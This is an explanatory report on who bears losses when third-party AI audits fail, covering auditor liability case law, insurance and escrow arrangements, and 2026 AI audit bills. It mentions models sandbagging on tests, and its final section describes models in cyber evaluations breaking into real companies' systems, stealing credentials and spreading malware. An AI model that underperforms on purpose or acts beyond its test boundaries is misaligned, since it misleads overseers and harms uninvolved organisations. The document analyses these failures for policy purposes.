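# Liability pools and escrow funds for failed third-party AI audits

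## How AI audits fail and who bears the loss

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that tests an AI system, or checks its developer's safety practices, and reports the result. The term covers bodies that call themselves evaluators, assessors or testing firms. Demand for their work is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes proposals for audits of particular uses of AI, for outside testers who would work inside AI companies, and for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a government licenses or designates.

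Some audit reports will turn out wrong. A hospital may rely on one to buy a system that then harms patients, or an investor may fund a developer whose safeguards never worked. The loss then falls on the developer, the auditor, an insurer or the person who relied on the report. The law on auditors, most of which developed from audits of company accounts, leaves much of the loss with the person who relied on the report.

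### Who pays the auditor and who relies on the report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audit work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a developer's claim is true, for example that a filter blocks requests for weapon designs. Evaluation measures how a system or a company behaves. Testers may send a model thousands of prompts, attack its safeguards, or set it a long task and record what it does. Most testers have only the access of an ordinary customer, but a few see more. For example, METR, a non-profit testing organisation, reviewed the developer Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including evidence that the public could not see.

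Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most third-party AI auditing. Across the field, developers usually set the terms too, negotiating a separate, confidential contract for each audit and deciding who may see their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people would not count a hired consultant as external oversight because of who pays the fee.

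Most of the legal trouble arises because the people who rely on an audit report are mostly not the people who paid for it. Brundage and colleagues list users, investors, insurers and policymakers, along with businesses and government agencies that lack the expertise to test a model themselves. A business might also use the audit in court to show that it took reasonable care in choosing the system.

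### Four kinds of failure

An audit is deficient if it fell short of the standard it claimed to meet, whether or not harm followed. An auditor who skips half the required tests has performed a deficient audit even if the system happens to be safe, while an audit that met its standard is not deficient just because it passed a dangerous system.

The plainest failure is careless work, such as testing last month's version of the model or copying the developer's figures without checking them. A court would call this negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonably competent practitioner would have taken. In AI, it is difficult to find a competent practitioner to compare with. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, found that more than half of the documents it examined did not specify an auditor's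 role, and attributed this to the likely absence of enforceable standards. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. A judge would have to base the standard of care on testimony from expert witnesses, who may disagree.

A careful auditor may also miss a danger because the science is weak. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons: a model may have been trained on the test questions, a benchmark may not measure what it is meant to measure, and some models score below their true ability when tested (known as sandbagging). If any competent auditor would have used the same test and got the same answer, the auditor was not negligent, however large the loss.

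As knowledge improves, an audit failure once put down to weak science can count as carelessness. Raji and colleagues report that the regular face-recognition tests run by the US standards institute NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years, the tests therefore did not show that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. An auditor who relied on those tests in 2015 had some excuse, but one who left out the same breakdown today would have very little.

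Sometimes the developer misleads the auditor, and present methods offer weak protection against this. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance on which only the top level rules out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Whether a deceived auditor was also negligent depends on the warnings it had, as an older case from accounting illustrates. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that showed Fred Stern, a New York rubber importer, with a net worth of about $1.07 million. The company was insolvent. As Cardozo recounts in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a junior accountant from the audit firm had just totaled the money customers owed Stern when the employee in charge of Stern's accounts added another $706,843.07 from fictitious sales to the ledger, below that total. The junior saw the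 new entry, included it, and put off checking it, and on the evidence a jury could find that nobody ever did. None of the seventeen invoices supporting the entry had a shipping number or a customer's order number, so checking them could have exposed the fraud.

A client may also misreport a sound audit, in which case the auditor is not at fault. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting on the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which makes hiring software, as an example of how a company that controls publication can manipulate the work of the auditors it hires.

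Finally, the test itself may cause damage. An auditor checking a model's hacking skills may leave a gap in the sealed test network, allowing the model to attack a stranger's computers. Even if the audit report is accurate, the auditor may have been negligent in setting up or supervising the test. The victim may never have heard of the audit.

### Claims against the auditor

To win a lawsuit over a failed audit, a claimant must show that the auditor was negligent, that the auditor owed the claimant a duty, and that the negligence caused the loss. In practice, the auditor must also have the money to pay.

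The client has the easiest claim because an auditor who works carelessly breaches their contract. Professional firms commonly include a liability cap, a clause that limits damages to a fixed sum or a multiple of the fee. If an auditor charges $200,000 and caps its liability at twice that, a client that loses $50 million can recover at most $400,000, or 0.8% of the loss. AI testing contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how common or how low these caps are.

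An AI auditor's client is usually the developer, who wanted a favourable report and knew more about the system than the auditor did. The developer has a reason to sue over a wrongly favourable report mainly when it has already had to compensate victims. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer might instead sue over an unfavourable report made in good faith, if the report led to a public backlash or a fall in the developer's share price.

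Outsiders who rely on an audit have a harder time recovering their losses. The lender in *Ultramares* refused to advance money to Stern without a certified balance sheet. It received one, relied on it to make loans, and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded it $187,576.32 against the auditors. New York's highest court threw out the award, although it agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence. The auditors had given Stern 32 certified copies and knew that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, but they did not know which lenders, or what the loans would be for or how large. Cardozo wrote that imposing a duty on those facts might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

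*Ultramares* left outsiders two ways to recover from an auditor. The first is fraud, which an outsider can always allege. Cardozo counted it as fraud for an auditor to certify something as known fact without knowing it, and he allowed that gross negligence can be evidence of fraud. The court sent that part of the lender's case back for a new trial. The second way applies when the purpose of the work was to inform that particular outsider. In an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, a seller asked public weighers to certify the weight of a shipment of beans and give the buyer a copy. The weight was wrong and the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to cover the overpayment because the whole purpose of their job was to inform that buyer. *Ultramares* is a New York decision, and other American states have different rules about which readers are protected.

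In England, the House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and then taken over the whole company. It alleged that Fidelity's accounts showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of over £400,000, and that the auditors had been negligent in certifying them. The courts assumed these facts were true to decide whether the auditors owed Caparo a duty at all. The House of Lords held that they owed it none, either as an investor or as an existing shareholder buying more shares. Someone who made a careless statement could be liable for the resulting financial loss only if they knew who would receive the statement and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it for that purpose. Parliament had required company audits so that shareholders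 could exercise their rights at general meetings, and Caparo had used the accounts for a different purpose, deciding what shares to buy.

On this reasoning, a hospital is in the same position as the buyer of the beans if it commissions its own test of a diagnostic system or if the auditor's contract names it as the recipient. If it only reads a summary on the developer's website, it is in the position of the lender in *Ultramares*. More people rely on an audit once it is published, but publication does not give them the right to sue for negligence. *Caparo* also implies that a statute requiring AI audits could change who can sue by stating whom the audits are meant to protect.

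Both decisions concern money lost by people who relied on a document. Cardozo distinguished such cases from those where a manufacturer's careless work threatens serious bodily injury, and the manufacturer may owe a duty of care even to users it has never dealt with. A patient hurt by an audited system could argue that the manufacturer's rule should apply, as could the owner of computers damaged by a badly contained test. It is uncertain how far this argument would succeed, because Cardozo left open whether the manufacturer's duty covered property damage, and an auditor who only reported on a product has done less than the company that made it.

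The claimant must next prove causation. The causal chain in *Ultramares* was short because a glance at the invoices would have exposed the fraud and the lender had made the certificate a condition of its loans. An AI claimant has to show that a careful audit would have found the danger, that somebody would then have fixed or withheld the system, and that this danger, rather than a later change, caused the harm. Suppose a careful test had a 60% chance of catching the flaw and the developer was 70% likely to act on a warning. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so a court that looked at the whole chain could find that the harm would probably have happened anyway. Developers also keep changing their systems after the audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

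A claimant who gets past all this may find that the auditor cannot pay. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, has about 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of dedicated safety testing has a few hundred people. The developers they examine are among the richest companies in the world. A judgment proportional to the harm would bankrupt the auditor and leave most of the loss with the victim. An auditor with little capital also has good reason to refuse to audit the riskiest systems.

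Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a set of recommendations from a University of Tokyo study group, imagined an auditor who takes due care and gives a clean opinion on the AI in a self-driving car, which then causes an accident. They wrote that very few people would do audits if the responsibility were too heavy, and suggested considering either an exemption from liability or an insurance system, but did not design one. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, also endorses liability insurance and compensation funds in general terms. The two remedies in the Tokyo paper affect victims very differently. With insurance, a third party helps pay for the loss. An exemption keeps auditors in business by leaving victims with the loss, which is why Brundage and colleagues would grant legal protection only to auditors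 who follow best practice, and only where it does not leave both developer and auditor free of liability.

### Instruments that could pay

Six arrangements come up often in discussions of professional failure. The examples below use an imaginary AI auditor that wrongly passed a hospital's diagnostic system, and all the sums are invented.

| Instrument | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity insurance | An insurer pays what the professional legally owes for mistakes at work, up to a limit. | A court orders the auditor to pay the hospital $3 million. The auditor pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays the rest. |
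| Mutual | An insurer belongs to the members it insures, who make good its shortfalls. | Thirty auditors own the insurer. Claims exceed its funds by $3 million, and each member owes another $100,000. |
| Liability pool | Many contributors pay into a common fund, which meets the covered losses of any of them. | Ten auditors put in $500,000 each. The fund pays $3 million for one auditor's mistake and has $2 million left. |
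| Escrow | A neutral party holds money and releases it, or declares it forfeit, when a stated condition is met. | A bank holds back $50,000 of the audit fee for two years. A review panel finds the audit deficient, and the bank sends the money to the hospital. |
| Surety bond | A guarantor promises to pay a third party if the professional fails in an obligation, and then reclaims the money from the professional. | The auditor cannot pay the judgment. The guarantor pays the hospital $1 million, the full amount of the bond, and pursues the auditor for it. |
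| Compensation fund | A levy on a whole profession pays injured outsiders directly, often when the wrongdoer cannot. | Every auditor pays 2% of its fees. The auditor goes bankrupt, and an injured patient applies to the fund and receives $80,000. |

The first $100,000 in the insurance example is the retention, the part of a loss that the insured party pays itself. The trigger is the event or finding that entitles a claimant to payment. The six arrangements differ in their triggers, and this matters more than their difference in size. Professional indemnity insurance covers legal liability, so if the hospital's claim fails under *Ultramares* or *Caparo*, the auditor owes nothing and the insurer pays nothing, whatever the size of the policy. A mutual that sells the same kind of cover has the same restriction. Escrow and compensation funds can use another trigger, such as a reviewer's finding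 that the audit was deficient, and so can pay people whose claims would fail in court. A pool or a bond can use either kind of trigger, depending on its terms.

### Three problems of shared cover

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the result. An auditor that could save $50,000 by skipping a round of tests has less reason to run them if an insurer covers losses from its mistakes. A retention, the part of a loss that the auditor must pay itself, restores some of that incentive.

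Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to join a scheme, and of the safest to leave, when everyone pays the same premium. If a scheme covers ten careful auditors who each cause $20,000 of claims in an average year and ten careless ones who each cause $100,000, a flat premium of $60,000 per auditor covers the total. The careful auditors are then paying three times what they cost, which gives them a strong reason to leave. If they do, the premium for the rest has to rise to $100,000. To charge the two groups different premiums, an insurer would need some way to measure the quality of an audit.

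Correlated loss means many claims arising at once from one shared cause, such as a flawed test that every auditor uses. Suppose a pool covers 20 auditors, each with a 5% chance of a claim in any year, and holds enough money for four claims. If the claims are independent, five or more arrive in the same year about once every 390 years. If every claim comes from a single benchmark that has a 5% chance each year of proving worthless, all 20 arrive together about once every 20 years. Both pools average one claim a year, but the second fails almost twenty times as often. The gap in the NIST face-recognition tests was this type of fault, since everyone who relied on the tests shared it.

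A pool can pass some of that danger on through reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer or pool buys against its own largest losses. The reinsurer must then estimate how often such losses will occur. But the risks of the most capable AI systems are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the reinsurer has little to base a price on.

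## What new AI audit laws say about paying for auditors' errors

American lawmakers have begun to regulate AI auditors but have done little to settle who pays for auditors' mistakes. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (final texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Three bills cover similar ground: the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, draft of 22 July). None of the five requires an AI auditor to carry insurance, post a bond or pay into a compensation fund. The European Union's AI Act does require its certifiers to insure themselves.

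| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | What happens to a bad auditor | What an audit does for the developer in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Nobody | The attorney general revokes its licence. | It creates a presumption against liability, which a claimant can rebut only by proving the defendant's own misconduct. |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Nobody | The commerce commissioner revokes its licence. | It creates a presumption against liability, with no stated grounds for rebuttal. |
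| California SB 813 | Nobody | A state agency may suspend or end its designation. | It counts as evidence but does not decide the case. |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A state agency may remove it from the register. | No stated effect |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above set levels of revenue and spending | The Commerce Department revokes its licence, if it has one. | No stated effect, but a licensed auditor is itself immune from most suits over catastrophes. |

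The audited company can usually pay the auditor directly. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act expressly allow this, and under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. The Ohio and Minnesota bills require auditors to be independent of the AI industry but have no rule on who pays for a verification.

### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio bill would let the state's attorney general license IVOs to verify that an AI system keeps a particular risk at an acceptable level. Each IVO proposes its own definition of "acceptable" and the measurements and tests it will use, and the attorney general decides whether the plan is adequate. Participation is voluntary, and developers that take part receive a presumption against liability, meaning a court starts by assuming that they owe the claimant nothing.

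The presumption applies to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A licensed IVO must have verified the system at the time of the injury, the injury must have arisen from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify, and the system must fall within any market segment named in the licence. To rebut the presumption, the claimant has to prove that the defendant did at least one of the following:

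- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- broke a promise it had made to the IVO;
- failed to meet a condition of the verification;
- failed to tell the IVO about new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards or other required information;
- failed to make a correction that the IVO had ordered.

The claimant must also prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one closely enough connected to it for the law to recognize. The claimant must prove both points by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. The list does not include ordinary carelessness by the developer or any carelessness by the auditor.

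Suppose an IVO promises in its plan to test a stroke-detection system on scans from ten hospitals, but uses scans from only two and verifies the system anyway. The developer has disclosed everything it knows and followed every instruction. The system then misses a patient's stroke, which leaves him with $2 million in care costs, and a proper test would have exposed the flaw. If he sues the developer, the presumption applies, because it requires the IVO to have verified the system but not to have done so well. He can't prove anything on the list, so he would probably recover nothing from the developer, even if he could show that it had been somewhat careless in building the system.

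The patient could try to sue the IVO. The bill gives him no new right to do so, so he would have to argue that auditors owe a duty to people who suffer physical injury, a question *Ultramares* left unsettled. The IVO might even claim the presumption for itself, because the presumption covers any civil action over an injury caused by a verified system and is not limited to particular defendants. However, most of the grounds for rebuttal make sense only for a developer or a business that uses the system. If a court agreed with the IVO, the patient would need to prove that it was at least reckless. Even if he won, the IVO might have no money to pay him.

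The attorney general must still revoke the IVO's licence if a verified system causes a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent, unless it is in the public interest to allow a chance to fix the problem first. Revoking the licence does not compensate the patient, and it removes the income the IVO might have used to pay a judgment.

Revocation also does not depend on fault. Suppose an IVO accepts one serious error per 100,000 scans and hospitals run a million scans a year. Ten patients a year will suffer serious errors even if the IVO measured the risk perfectly. If each of those errors counts as a material harm, any IVO that verifies a widely used system can expect to face revocation.

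Revoking an IVO's licence may also leave its other clients without the presumption's protection against later claims, because the presumption requires verification by a licensed IVO. If an IVO had thirty clients, one accident that led to revocation could expose all of them, so the attorney general would come under pressure to let it keep its licence.

The bill charges auditors (IVOs) application and renewal fees, which the attorney general may spend only on administrative costs, including processing applications, auditing the IVOs and paying an advisory council. Developers gain most from the presumption but pay no levy for it.

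The best case for such a bill is that it would prevent injuries by persuading developers to accept audits they could otherwise refuse. Suppose a group of systems would injure 100 people a year without the bill, and 30 of those people would win compensation, leaving 70 with nothing. If verification prevented 40 injuries and the presumption defeated every remaining claim, 60 people would have nothing. In this example, the bill leaves fewer people uncompensated only if verification prevents more than 30 injuries, and a deficient audit may prevent none.

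### Minnesota's shorter version

The Minnesota bill, introduced in March 2026, closely follows Ohio's. Verification is voluntary, and fees offset administrative costs. The commerce commissioner must revoke an IVO's licence after material harm unless the commissioner allows time for a fix. The conditions for the presumption are also nearly the same, but the bill does not list the grounds on which a claimant can rebut the presumption or set a standard of proof.

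A court would have to decide what evidence is enough to rebut the Minnesota presumption, and its decision could make the presumption much weaker than Ohio's. If ordinary evidence of a developer's negligence were enough, the stroke patient would be in much the same position as he is today, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove it. If the court required proof of deliberate wrongdoing, he could be as badly off as in Ohio.

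The bill would help him get evidence, because an IVO would have to keep for ten years all documents about its assessment and later monitoring of a system. Ohio requires IVOs to keep only the documents they used to prepare their annual reports. In a case over a test that used two hospitals instead of ten, those records could settle what the IVO did.

### California's two laws

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of old versions can mislead. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of an early version, describes a framework that might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. A later version would have created a standards commission, which GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes. The signed law contains neither. The state senate accepted the final amendments on 30 August 2026 by 37 votes to none, and Governor Newsom signed the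 bill ten days later.

Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. In those procedures, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Harm caused by an audited system is not on the list, so the agency could remove an IVO for careless work before anyone got hurt, and could keep a careful IVO even after a system it audited caused harm.

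In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer of the stroke-detection system could show a jury that it had hired an IVO, and the patient could reply that the IVO had skipped eight of the ten hospitals. An audit that departed so far from its standard might not qualify under this rule. The patient could still win by proving the developer was negligent, and the developer could then claim against the auditor under their contract, up to any liability cap. The risk of losing gives developers a financial reason to avoid careless auditors, and Ohio's presumption would weaken that incentive.

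The law helps a patient less if he sues the auditor. It provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, so the patient would still have to prove duty, negligence and causation.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered with the same agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, disclose anything they could not examine, and sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements. They must keep the documents that support their results for ten years.

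These duties would make a deficient audit easier to prove. A judge could compare the work with a published standard, and a false signed statement could support the kind of fraud claim Cardozo allowed in *Ultramares*. However, the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited. Under the reasoning in *Caparo*, that makes it harder for a customer or investor to argue that the audit was meant to protect them.

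Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may investigate. After giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, the agency may remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the state attorney general or another enforcement authority. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead. The law does not entitle the person who made the report to any money.

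The law creates a fund, called the AI Auditors Registration Fund, but the agency may spend it only on administering the law. Registration fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of that work, so the fund cannot build up a surplus for victims. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reported the agency's estimate that administration would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered that whole sum, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, none of it for compensation. General tax revenue could pay part of the cost.

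### Federal immunity for auditors

Of the five texts, only the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory. It covers developers of the AI models that require the most computation, and its requirements depend on their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether its framework and safety practices were adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months.

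A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified had not reached an acceptable level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is fairer to a careful auditor than Ohio's. But the bill defines a model's level of safety as acceptable when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could weigh those differently, so it would be hard to prove either one wrong.

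A developer that broke the rules on audits could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill also bars IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but sets no fine for doing so. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, even if its assessment was negligent. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Examples include an attack with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that the model carries out on its own.

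The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. If an IVO knowingly signed a false report and the model then destroyed $3 billion of property but hurt no one, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO. A bereaved family could sue, but it would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and it could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. Conduct consistent with the IVO's legal obligations could not count as wilful misconduct.

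The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits. Congress paired that protection with a compensation fund for people seriously injured by those products, but the FRONTIER Act has no such fund.

Immunity might cost the victims of a catastrophe little money, since small auditors could not pay such losses anyway, and it might keep those auditors in the market. But an auditor that cannot owe damages for negligence has little reason to insure against them, so no insurer would have a financial reason to check how well it tests for catastrophic risks. The auditor's main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

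The immunity covers licensed IVOs, so the auditors who perform the annual compliance checks could still be sued unless they were also acting as IVOs. An IVO may hand part of its assessment to a specialist subcontractor, who would take on the IVO's obligations for that part. The draft does not clearly extend the immunity to subcontractors, so a small testing firm could face a claim from which the larger firm that hired it was immune.

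The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVOs' licensing and duties but doesn't mention their immunity. It explains that the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

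A liability presumption like Ohio's would probably survive that restriction, because it protects developers and places no obligation on them. If both bills passed, a firm could hold both an Ohio licence and a federal one. State law might then prevent someone injured in a catastrophe in Ohio from recovering damages from an honest developer, and federal law might prevent them from recovering damages from a careless auditor.

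The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 would not help that person either. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that its terms include an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary and does not define who may be the auditor, so it is a weak basis for claiming that an audit fell short.

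### Bans on pay that depends on results

An auditor who earns more for a favourable report has a reason to write one. The FRONTIER Act would therefore bar a developer from making payment for its annual compliance audit, or the amount paid, depend on the results. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider a similar rule for IVOs, which could accept reasonable market rates from the companies they assess but not terms that tie payment to the results.

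These rules could create a problem for escrow. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 for an audit, with $50,000 of it held in escrow for two years. A contract that released the $50,000 only if the system passed would plainly break the ban. A contract that made the auditor forfeit the money if a review panel found the audit deficient is probably lawful, because payment would depend on the quality of the work, not on whether the system passed. Still, someone could argue that the words "any payment" prohibit it.

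Forfeiting the money whenever the system causes harm is riskier. If a system that passes has a 10% chance of causing harm within two years, and the developer never releases one that fails, the auditor can expect $195,000 for a pass and $200,000 for a fail. The auditor's expected pay then depends on the verdict, even though the contract does not mention it. A review panel that looked only at audits followed by harm would create a similar bias, because it would rarely examine a report that had kept a system off the market. Reviewing a random sample of passes and fails would reduce the problem.

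If the forfeited money went back to the developer, the developer would profit from having its auditor found deficient. It might also give the developer a financial interest in the auditor, which the FRONTIER Act would forbid for compliance audits. Sending the money to injured people or a compensation fund would avoid this. The auditor could also put up a deposit from its own funds. The developer would then pay the whole fee unconditionally, so the ban on conditional payment would be less likely to apply.

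The federal ban appears in the rules for annual compliance audits. For IVOs, the bill would have the Under Secretary write regulations on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, and those regulations could expressly permit or forbid a deposit or escrow.

### Whether regulators could require insurance

Some of these texts leave regulators room to add an insurance requirement, most clearly in California. SB 813 lists the minimum criteria that the Government Operations Agency must consider before designating an IVO, and the agency could add proof of insurance to them. Under AB 1405, the agency may adopt further standards on independence, competence and professional conduct, as well as any regulations reasonably necessary to the law's purposes, but those powers less clearly cover an insurance requirement. Paying victims from the registration fund would require a new statute.

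Ohio's bill lets the attorney general ask an applicant for any other information, which could include a certificate of insurance. Refusing a licence for lack of a certificate would be harder to defend, because the bill bases the licence on the applicant's independence and on whether its plan would control the risk. An auditor can meet both criteria without being able to pay a claim.

The federal Under Secretary could make any rules reasonably necessary to administer IVO licensing, which might include requiring insurance. For catastrophic losses, though, such insurance would cover little beyond the cost of defending lawsuits, because the immunity would leave IVOs liable only for wilful misconduct, and insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

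If the FRONTIER Act passed, a state could probably still require its own auditors to carry insurance, because the bill's limit on state law concerns new obligations on developers. Even then, an ordinary liability policy would pay the stroke patient only if he won his case against the IVO, and in Ohio he might also have to overcome the presumption.

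## The 2026 AI testing breaches and the insurance open to auditors

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had broken into the computers of outside organisations during safety tests. All four had used the same AI auditor, a Tel Aviv security firm called Irregular, which measures how well unreleased models can hack. The firm had about 45 employees and had raised roughly $80 million from investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*

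### What happened in the tests

In a typical test, Irregular asks a model to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and they treated many of the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

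Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of those runs reached a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model took login credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, malicious software that a model had put online ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company. In the last, a model entered a third organisation's systems and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

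Meta said in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an unnamed outside service. A spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* cites a report by the news site The Information that the model altered the victim's internal environment. OpenAI described a similar case in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

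Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google says it made sure the companies knew, and that the model stopped each time and caused no harm (Eastern Eye, *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). The four developers' accounts add up to eight organisations, but the number may be lower because several models attacked the same website.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". Staff had checked the fictional name but missed a little-known real site. The firm says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to notice. It usually has to finish a set of tests within 48 to 72 hours. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a London technology event that human error and time pressure caused the faulty isolation controls,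 according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Meta blamed Irregular, but Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests more closely.

None of these accounts gives a figure for the losses or mentions a lawsuit, an insurance claim or a payment to a victim, though there may have been private settlements. In July, Anthropic was helping two of its three victims repair the damage and was still trying to reach the third, but it did not say who was paying. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. Google did not announce its incidents until the press reported them. Its reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms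 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that it thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did make a public demand after OpenAI models broke into it during another test in July. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

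### One loss under three policies

Suppose a testing firm makes a similar mistake, and a model copies several hundred customer records from a small retailer. The retailer spends $250,000 on investigators, repairs and letters to customers, and loses $150,000 in sales.

The retailer must first show that the firm is legally liable. The retailer never relied on an audit report, so it doesn't have to prove that the report was meant for it, but a court might still doubt that the firm owed a stranger a duty to prevent purely financial loss. Proving negligence would be easier if the firm's chief executive had publicly admitted an error. The firm could reply that the retailer had protected its own systems poorly. Irregular similarly says that the website in its tests lacked several common security practices. If the court found the retailer 25% to blame, it might reduce the award from $400,000 to $300,000.

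Professional indemnity insurance, which American insurers usually call errors and omissions (E&O) cover, fits best because running the test was the firm's professional service. If the policy covers claims by strangers as well as clients and has a $100,000 retention, the firm would pay the first $100,000 and the insurer would pay the other $200,000.

The details of the policy could reduce or eliminate that sum. Some insurers set a much lower limit for losses involving AI. If that limit were $50,000, the firm would have to pay the other $250,000 itself. CSIS also describes advice, drawn up with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, to check how cyber and technology E&O policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI model does on its own.

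Another common clause treats all claims arising from the same error as one claim. Suppose the firm's mistake harms eight organisations and it owes each $300,000, or $2.4 million in total. The policy pays up to $1 million per claim. If the insurer treats the losses as one claim, it pays $1 million and the firm owes the remaining $1.4 million. If it treats them as eight, the firm pays eight retentions of $100,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $1.6 million, provided the annual limit is high enough. In a case like Irregular's, the firm and its insurer could argue over whether one faulty scenario or three caused the breaches.

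Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder's own systems and claims by people whose data it held. In this case, the records were on the retailer's computers. Some cyber policies also cover the policyholder when an attack spreads from its network to someone else's. That would be the testing firm's best argument, but the same problem with the word "user" could arise. The retailer's own cyber policy might pay sooner, and the retailer's insurer could then sue the testing firm to recover the money.

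General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to physical property and some other harms, such as libel. It would probably pay nothing for the copied records. In the 2000s and 2010s, American insurers increasingly excluded losses of electronic data from these policies. A test that damaged a machine or injured someone would more likely be covered, although these policies often also exclude mistakes in professional testing.

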